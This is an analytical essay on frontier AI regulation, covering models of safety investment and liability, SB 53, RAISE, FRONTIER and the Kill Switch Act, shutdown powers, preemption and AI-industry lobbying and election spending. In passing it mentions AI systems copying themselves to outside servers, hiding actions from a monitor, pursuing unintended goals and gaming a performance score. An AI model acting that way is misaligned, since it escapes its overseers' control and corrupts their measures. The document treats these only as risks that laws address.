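*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studied a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. One provider sells access to a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents harm these businesses but not the provider. For example, if a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the travel agency's reputation suffers.

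The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add.
4. The businesses decide how much to produce, and their combined output determines prices. Economists call this Cournot competition.

More training data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. The provider's data helps every business, though less per example than data a business collects for its own task.

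Competition pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a business's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense.

The provider tends to invest too little in safety because it pays the full cost of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Under subscription fees, suppose it captures half of the surplus that its model creates for each business, and that the value of its data to them is the square root of the quantity. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it invests a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry, as long as the businesses are also investing. The businesses make up the shortfall, so the total level of safety stays the same, but each of them pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Together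 they would be willing to pay the provider more to do it, but each negotiates its fee separately, so none has a reason to make that payment.

A minimum standard for the provider can solve this problem. While the businesses are still investing, a moderate standard raises the industry's total profit. A stricter one raises safety further but cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. A standard for the businesses makes the final product safer, or has no effect if they already meet it, and neither kind of standard lowers safety.

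Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of contracts probably matters as well, and whether a weak rule backfires may depend on it. In the earlier model, the companies agree on how to divide the revenue before the developer invests, so a developer that cuts corners keeps all the money it saves. Tsoy's provider invests first and bargains afterwards. If it cuts corners, its customers face higher costs and will only agree to pay lower fees.

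In an extension of the model that covers legal liability, a law that moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider doesn't change anyone's safety spending or profit, because the provider raises its fees by the same amount. A developer that fights such a law may therefore have little at stake, provided its customers can pay and its fees can adjust freely. New liability, however, increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it can reduce safety spending by making the whole business less profitable.

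Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. If customers find it hard to switch, competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged. This result doesn't settle worries about a race between developers, because those worries are mostly about catastrophic risk, which Tsoy explicitly leaves out. The model covers frequent, smaller failures whose number falls predictably with more training data. It also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

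### How much a developer can lose

Neither supply-chain model deals with accidents that mainly hurt outsiders. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates these from accidents that hurt customers. Customers who fear a faulty product can refuse to buy it, so competition gives companies some reason to prevent accidents that hurt customers. It gives them much less reason to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model under test copying itself to outside servers and committing crimes there. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from the insurance mandate he recommends, although he states that the company did not fund the research.

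The law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if its assets would not cover the damages it could owe. In the illustrative model, this caps L. A start-up worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, even if an accident does $200 billion of damage. With the other numbers unchanged, the start-up would save only $0.25 billion a year under the common rule, so it would oppose the rule.

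Large developers have more to lose from an accident than small ones do. This could lead them to support a rule that small developers oppose, though observers may suspect them of trying to raise rivals' costs.

Trout tested which companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. Using figures from the first half of 2025, he thought such a bill could bankrupt many AI start-ups, but was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have since grown so much that his assessment of them is out of date.

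He concluded that limited assets were not the main problem. He asked readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and he doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently, though this is an intuition rather than a finding. He gave more weight to other pressures, such as the race for market share, the ease with which rivals can benefit from a company's safety research, and overconfident founders. He also listed shared exposure, though not by that name, since an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would damage the whole industry's reputation.

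Insurance could give developers a financial incentive to prevent catastrophes, because insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. It currently provides little of that incentive. Trout expects existing policies to cover most small AI accidents but says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim.

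Trout therefore proposes that governments require insurance specifically for catastrophic risks, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would then pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a direct reason to inspect one another's work. However, premiums alone might not change developers' behavior much. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, a fairly priced $20 billion policy costs $0.2 billion a year. Even waiving the whole premium would not pay for $1 billion of precautions, so the insurer would have to make the precautions a condition of cover.

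### The numbers nobody knows

The predictions are sensitive to values that nobody has measured. With the original figures, a developer supports the common rule if it puts p above about 0.67%. Two companies with identical finances would disagree about the rule if one put p at 1% and the other at 0.5%, and experts disagree by far more than that. There is no record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to calculate a rate, and insurers that exclude the risk don't publish a price for it. In the model, a company needs a belief about p to know its interest, so interest and belief are not rival explanations.

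The harm to the public, H, is just as uncertain. In the case where all five developers oppose the rule, society gains from it only if an accident would cost the public more than $50 billion, which is far above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in property damage.

L depends partly on politics, because much of a developer's loss after a rival's accident would come from the government's reaction, which developers can try to influence. A company that expects to talk lawmakers out of a crackdown has a smaller L and less reason to accept rules beforehand. R is somewhat easier to estimate, since researchers can compare compliance costs with revenues, but it also depends on where lawmakers set the thresholds and whether customers would switch suppliers.

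Companies may not make this calculation at all. Trout points out that the leaders of the main developers talk about advanced AI as a technology that could decide humanity's future. Someone who believes that may care far more about the months a precaution takes than about its $1 billion cost. Even an overconfident developer would support the law if it were certain it would never have an accident but thought each of its four rivals had a 1% chance of one. It would still expect a $1 billion rule to save it $1.2 billion, though it would believe that only its rivals needed the rule.

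## Who gains and loses power under the laws and bills

In the formal models, a developer's support for a rule depended on which companies the rule covered and how it changed their competitive positions. Legal texts specify which companies are covered and give evidence about the competitive effects. They also show transfers of power that the formal models leave out, such as who may switch an AI model off and who may object. They cannot show how officials will use these powers.

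### What developers must disclose

Under California's SB 53, developers still decide whether to release a model, but large developers must now explain how they make that decision and follow the process they describe. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, they must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, which often begins before customers have access. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

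New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The FRONTIER Act would create similar duties nationally, but its $1 million penalty could apply for each day a violation continued. The EU's AI Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

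For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be 0.005% of that revenue. A FRONTIER violation that lasted a year could cost the developer $365 million, or about 1.8%, and the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. Fixed penalties weigh more on small companies. For a developer with $50 million in annual revenue, one day's maximum fine under FRONTIER would be 2% of that revenue.

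Governments would learn more than the public. Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from most of what they publish under FRONTIER, but would have to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of their own reports. Large developers would also have to register with the department each year and name their main owners. A privately held developer would have to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. Operating without a current registration would cost $10,000 a day. Registration is much weaker than licensing because the bill gives officials no express power to refuse it.

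### Who checks the developer's work

Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit of whether a developer follows its safeguards. FRONTIER would require the same of large developers and would also require very large ones to hire an independent verification organization.

The verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $500 billion and sees a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. A second verifier that puts the chance at 60% would calculate an expected harm of $600 billion and fail the model. The bill therefore lets private organizations make a judgment on which experts disagree widely, and it lets benefits to customers offset dangers to people who never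 use the model.

Verifiers would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was good enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill text penalises a developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or reply to its report, but does not expressly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. A developer could disagree in writing and carry on unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. The revisions Trahan outlined on 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That would shift more everyday decisions to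 the government than an emergency power would, because safeguards can be inadequate long before a catastrophe is imminent. But Trahan published a summary without the bill text, so the standard officials would have to meet is unknown.

Auditors and verifiers would depend on customers created by the law. A developer would choose and pay its own auditor but could not make payment depend on the result. If only about five companies needed verifiers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates, losing one client could mean losing a fifth of the market. A verifier known for strictness might then struggle to find work.

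Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues that FRONTIER deals with this by licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails. If a model turned out to be inadequately protected, its verifier would lose its licence unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to put problems in writing. But the rule helps only if officials discover the failure, and a lenient verifier might collect fees for years before they did.

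Verifiers would also face little danger from lawsuits. The bill would make them immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a claimant proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few might enter the business, because one disaster could bankrupt a verifier. But victims could not recover their losses from a careless verifier if the developer ran out of money.

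A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The EU gives its own officials a larger role. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Its evaluators don't depend on developers for business, but the Commission has to find and pay qualified people.

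### Who can stop a model

The EU's AI Act gives officials the power to take a model off the market, and several American proposals would too, but SB 53 does not. The Act and the proposals differ greatly in who holds this power and what limits it.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | When | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The provider breaks its duties, or an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | EU courts can review the decision; no fixed expiry |
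| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Orders lapse after 45 days, or 90 if final; hearing at the department; court review of final orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | Action must be proportionate; court review; no fixed expiry |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe | The judge must agree first |

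A FRONTIER order could take effect quickly. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requested one that day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The final order could last until mid-July, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but could also choose the hearing officer. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one.

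A developer that earned $20 billion a year from the suspended model would lose about $2.5 billion in those 45 days, or roughly $55 million a day. The bill's maximum civil penalty for defying an order is $10 million per violation per day, so a developer facing only that penalty might find it cheaper to disobey. The bill therefore adds prison terms of up to 10 years for people who wilfully break an order.

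The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Operators would have to be able to shut these systems down. Incidents that could justify an order under the bill include unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a much lower bar than FRONTIER's. Other incidents would qualify without any damage, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Read literally, the last category could cover a customer-service agent that learns to manipulate its performance score, although any order would have to be proportionate.

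The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, so it could reach a judge sooner than under FRONTIER. But a Kill Switch order would continue until someone lifted it, whereas a FRONTIER order would expire unless the Secretary acted again. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, but no one would face prison.

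Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered that hack. The incident began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. FRONTIER also covers development and internal use, but its Secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage.

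Anthropic's draft would set similar minimums for harm. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Going to a judge first protects the company against a mistaken or vindictive order but adds some delay. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay could be short, but they would have to assess technical evidence in that time.

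Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she has proposed but not yet introduced as a bill, would go much further by requiring companies to get permission to operate at all. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that her plan includes federal approval before release, a government-controlled kill switch, and loss of a company's charter for especially serious misconduct.

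### The Fable halt and the fear of state overreach

Critics of these powers worry that officials could use them to punish a company they dislike, help its rivals or extract favours. The US government has already shown it can halt a frontier model without a safety statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model. The controls temporarily blocked access to the company's new models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

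Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. Congress designed them mainly to keep sensitive technology from hostile states, and gave officials wide discretion for that purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the procedural rules that bind other agencies, and companies lose the usual right to challenge a decision in court as arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

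Under FRONTIER, a final order would need written reasons, a factual basis and conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones, with redactions where needed. The developer could see the evidence, and a judge could set a final order aside as arbitrary. These requirements would give the company and Congress a record they could use to challenge a bad order, though they would not prevent one.

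The Fable case therefore weakens one version of the overreach argument. Developers would still be subject to federal halts if FRONTIER were voted down, because the government already has a broader and less accountable power to order them. The case does not show that officials abused that power, and a halt that looked arbitrary to a company could still have had a good reason.

A new statute could also add a second power without replacing the first. FRONTIER includes a clause meant to prevent this, which makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other action taken on that ground. But officials who said they were keeping technology from China could argue that the clause did not apply, and a court would have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was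 a substantial part of their reasoning.

FRONTIER also defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending" one, and sets no minimum probability. A Secretary who wanted to stop a model might find experts to support a finding of imminent risk, and judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. The bill would limit how long and how secretly a Secretary could act more than it would limit the range of cases in which the Secretary could act.

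The Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so it would add to the government's existing powers. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic had just lost access to its own market, so self-interest could explain this provision, but so could a sincere belief that a judge should approve such orders. These motives are hard to separate, but the draft also requires audits and reports that would cost Anthropic money and would not be needed for protection from export controls alone.

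### What each actor gains and loses

The table covers the main effects across all the laws and proposals. "Disclosure" includes both safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Actor | Disclosure | Outside audit | Licence or charter | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Lose secrecy; pay for reports | Pay the auditor and open their records | Lose the right to operate without permission | Lose final say over release; can appeal |
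| Smaller developers | Face fewer duties | Mostly exempt until they grow | Face a high barrier to entry | Depends on the bill |
| Open-weight developers | Same as others of their size | Same as others of their size | May have to prove safety before an irreversible release | Cannot recall copies |
| Auditors | Gain records to check | Gain paying clients | May lose work to government testers | Can alert officials |
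| Users | Gain information | Can read redacted findings | May wait longer for products | May lose access |
| Staff | Gain some legal protection | Can speak to auditors | May gain a union seat on the board | Have no formal role |
| States | Receive reports, but may lose the right to make rules | May lose the right to require audits | Would advise a federal authority | Have no role in federal orders |
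| Federal government | Gains information | Licenses verifiers | Decides who may operate | Issues the order or asks a judge for one |

### The barrier-to-entry argument

Large developers lose discretion under every proposal, but they might accept that in return for rules that keep newcomers out. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office answers in a statement that FRONTIER ties its duties to "substantial AI research and development investments" so that smaller companies can concentrate on building technology.

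The thresholds mostly support this reply. A company with little revenue that trained a frontier model under FRONTIER would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would not need an auditor until it reached the "large" tier, or a verifier until it reached the "very large" one. The most expensive duty would therefore fall on the leaders and not on their closest challengers, which is the reverse of what a developer trying to raise its rivals' costs would want.

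The argument is stronger for a company that has just grown past the threshold for large developers. Once the law had been in force for a year, such a company would have 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. If qualified auditors were scarce, they might be too busy with long-standing clients to take on a new one. Larger developers would also have had years to influence what auditors regard as normal practice.

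June's discussion draft used a simpler test, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes as a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, with audits every six months for every company above it. Anthropic's June policy framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would also cover a developer of very large models with less AI revenue than that if its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. That makes Anthropic's test harder on some challengers, but also more likely to cover a dangerous model from a company that has nothing to sell yet. An observer cannot tell from the threshold alone which effect Anthropic intended.

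Jayapal's proposal would create a far higher barrier to entry. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every charter would need renewal after 10 years. Established companies would have more lobbyists to win a vote in Congress, so the proposal is close to the control of entry that Stigler thought industries wanted most.

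But her plan would hurt many of the same companies. A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not operate in search or social media. Google does all of these things. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was safe and followed the rules. Former competition regulator Lina Khan supports the idea and compares AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. The plan still lacks details that would greatly affect how it worked, including a definition of "AI company".

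Open-weight developers could end up exempt or shut out. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted or similar service, so a developer that only publishes its weights may fall outside it. If the government later extended the definition of a covered company to include such developers, they could not comply, because nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. FRONTIER would treat releasing weights as a significant change that requires a new public report. An emergency order would by default cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind outsiders only if they knew about it and acted together with the developer.

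### Users and staff

Users would gain access to published frameworks, model reports and audit summaries. Few would read them, but journalists, researchers and business customers could. For example, a bank choosing between two models could compare how their developers dealt with an auditor's criticisms.

The laws and bills rarely give people who receive information a right to act on it. Neither SB 53 nor FRONTIER lets a user sue over a breach. FRONTIER would require the government to review every incident report from a developer but would let it ignore reports from the public. The bill leaves general state laws in place, so someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a developer's failure to follow its published framework might help prove the case. Jayapal's plan would strengthen companies' liability for harm.

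A shutdown would also harm users. A hospital that had built its records system around one model would get no hearing before a FRONTIER order took effect, although the Secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to addressing this, as it would require companies to notify their users of an order where practicable, and officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems.

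Staff have gained most in California. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. The protection covers people whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so a salesperson or an outside contractor who noticed a problem might not qualify.

Federal proposals are less consistent on whistleblower protections. The June discussion draft and Anthropic's draft include them, but FRONTIER as introduced does not. Employees could use the confidential channel that FRONTIER would open to the public, but the bill would not stop their company from firing them for it. Obernolte and Lieu support a separate whistleblower bill, which has been with a House committee since May 2025. SB 53's protections would probably survive because FRONTIER's preemption clause covers disclosures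 by developers, not by their staff.

### What states would give up

FRONTIER would leave states free to regulate how people and businesses use AI, to protect children, and to set rules for their own purchases. States would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is meant to cover, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

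States would lose the power to write a stricter rule when they thought the federal one had failed. In exchange, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal law. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

Large developers would gain a single set of rules, which the bill's supporters say would benefit everyone. Representative Scott Peters praised its "clear, uniform" standards. Consumer groups had objected to the June draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

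The July bill narrowed the subjects on which states would lose power but dropped the draft's three-year limit on both that loss and the federal safety duties. The bill would restrict states more than it would obligate companies, because its ban on state rules would cover every developer of an AI model, while the federal duties would start at 10^26 operations. A model just below that line would be free of both federal and state requirements on catastrophic risk in the three areas, however capable it was.

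The timing also favours developers. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish a framework and hire an auditor. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one began. The verification duty would start even later, up to a year after the government licensed the first verifier with room for a client, and would never start if the government licensed none.

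Trahan's November outline would set a federal floor, preserving stricter state laws and displacing only weaker ones. This matters more since the midterm elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more states, as Lau and colleagues report. Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling, which would block stricter state laws. Under a floor, developers would lose the certainty of a single set of rules, and courts would have to decide which of two laws is stricter. That is easy when a state sets a shorter deadline for the same report, but it would be harder to compare Illinois's audit, which checks whether a developer kept its promises, with a federal verifier's judgment of whether those promises were good enough.

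## What lobbying and campaign spending records show

Developers and their investors have spent heavily to influence these bills and the elections of the legislators who vote on them. US law requires them to report part of this spending. The reports show who paid and roughly how much, but not what the money achieved.

### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report each quarter their total spending, the bills and subjects they discussed, and the offices they contacted, but not whether they supported or opposed a bill. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act and Nvidia listed export controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. The updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as Lau and colleagues report, so Nvidia would lose potential customers.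 The two filings alone do not show whether the companies were allies or opponents.

Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use when they report their spending. OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law, while Nvidia used one from tax law, Infobae reports. Only the tax definition includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures therefore omit anything they spent on lobbying in Sacramento or Albany, where legislators passed two of the existing frontier safety laws.

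Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each of them. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, or roughly $3.3 million and $2.5 million a quarter. Both companies' spending was about the same as in earlier years, according to digi.no's Norwegian report *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

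The growth has come from companies that used to lobby very little. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending less than $300,000 in 2023. In the first half of 2026, they reported $2.22 million and $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and by the end of the third quarter their totals had reached about $3.8 million and $5.6 million. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. Google also trains frontier models, but its lobbying budget has barely changed, perhaps because it can reassign its existing lobbyists to new subjects.

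A company's total lobbying spending is a poor guide to how much it cares about safety rules, because the total covers other issues too. OpenAI lobbied on copyright as well as safety oversight, and Anthropic lobbied on children's safety and data centers' electricity costs. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks companies lobby for government support as much as against regulation.

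Even simple totals can be uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, gives about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. That explains why Nvidia's figure is hard to compare with the others, but not why adding up the same filings would produce different totals. POGO may have added fees reported by outside lobbying firms, in which case it could have counted some money twice. By POGO's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

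### The two election networks

A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission who its donors are and which candidates it spends money to support or oppose. But donors can avoid publicity by giving to a nonprofit that keeps their names private. If the nonprofit then gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists only the nonprofit as the donor.

Leading the Future, initially the larger AI network, launched in August 2025. Its main donors are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It spends through two arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI companies, including a large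 stake in OpenAI, so an interest-based explanation would predict its support for light rules.

Two former members of Congress who want stricter AI safeguards, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending its gifts on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

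The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders don't know who paid for many of Public First's election ads. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google are among the donors, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. Anthropic's restricted gifts may also have helped indirectly, by paying for public education and so freeing the group's other money for elections.

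Leading the Future is not fully transparent either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that the group passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules.

The networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. Both accept some regulation and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over preemption.

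### Why the totals differ

Press reports give very different totals because they count different things. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives the largest figure, which combines AI with the cryptocurrency industry. Subtracting crypto's $170.5 million leaves $79.5 million, which matches Stan's figure for the AI groups alone. NDTV Profit gives a total for each network, while Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) repeats what Leading the Future says it has raised.

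| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $79 million | Stan | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by both AI networks in primaries only |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Spending by Leading the Future |
| More than $63 million | NDTV Profit | Spending by Public First, on its own count |
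| $125 million | Scripps News | Donations to Leading the Future |
| More than $140 million | Axios | Leading the Future's claim for itself and its affiliates |

The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, about $38 million more than the count for House and Senate seats. Some of the difference probably went to state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. General advertising and staff could account for more of it.

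Leading the Future spent $54 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. The total, about $75 million, is well short of what it said it had raised. The difference may be pledges that donors never paid or costs that the spending figure leaves out.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) won, although two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published the count. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 (59%) won. These win rates don't measure the groups' influence, because Leading the Future spread much of its money across safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway.

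In a hypothetical example, one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. A rival backs 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance, so it should expect eight or nine winners. If its money turns two defeats into victories, it ends up with 10 or 11. The rival's win rate is still much lower than the first group's, even if only the rival's money affected results.

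The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, shows how large this effect can be. A spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Win rates in close races can understate the influence of spending, because donors often send late money to candidates who are already in trouble.

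A donor may still have reason to back a candidate who would win anyway, since the winner may be grateful and take the donor's calls. If so, the winner's later behavior matters more than the election result, and Leading the Future's record by that measure is mixed. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which suits the network better, but he may have held that view before it spent nearly $600,000 on him.

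The advertisements are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because most of them did not discuss it. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Leading the Future praised Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". If he had won purely because of those ads, voters would not have endorsed any position on AI.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

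The networks fought each other hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former data scientist who sponsored the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which is slightly less than the sum of those figures and about 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

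Leading the Future attacked Bores for his work at Palantir, which had contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left because of the company's work for the agency. Other ads linked him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, whose super PAC had supported Bores in 2022. Public First's ads praised the RAISE Act, according to the Los Angeles Times. A third group, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million supporting Bores. Its two main donors worked on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

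Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, said the backlash against the attacks had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin is not a neutral source, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent anything.

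Interest easily explains the spending against Bores, since investors in AI companies were trying to defeat a candidate who wrote a law regulating those companies. But the RAISE Act was already law, and a new member of Congress has little influence. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argued that the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If she is right, Leading the Future could gain from the race even if its ads changed few votes, as long as other politicians believed the ads had worked.

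Bores lost despite having almost twice as much outside money behind him, which contradicts a simple power-based explanation in which the side with more money wins. Money may still have mattered, because attack ads may do more per dollar than supportive ones. It is harder to check whether the race frightened other candidates, because candidates who keep quiet about AI rarely say why. At least two candidates, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, were not deterred. They wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, and both won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

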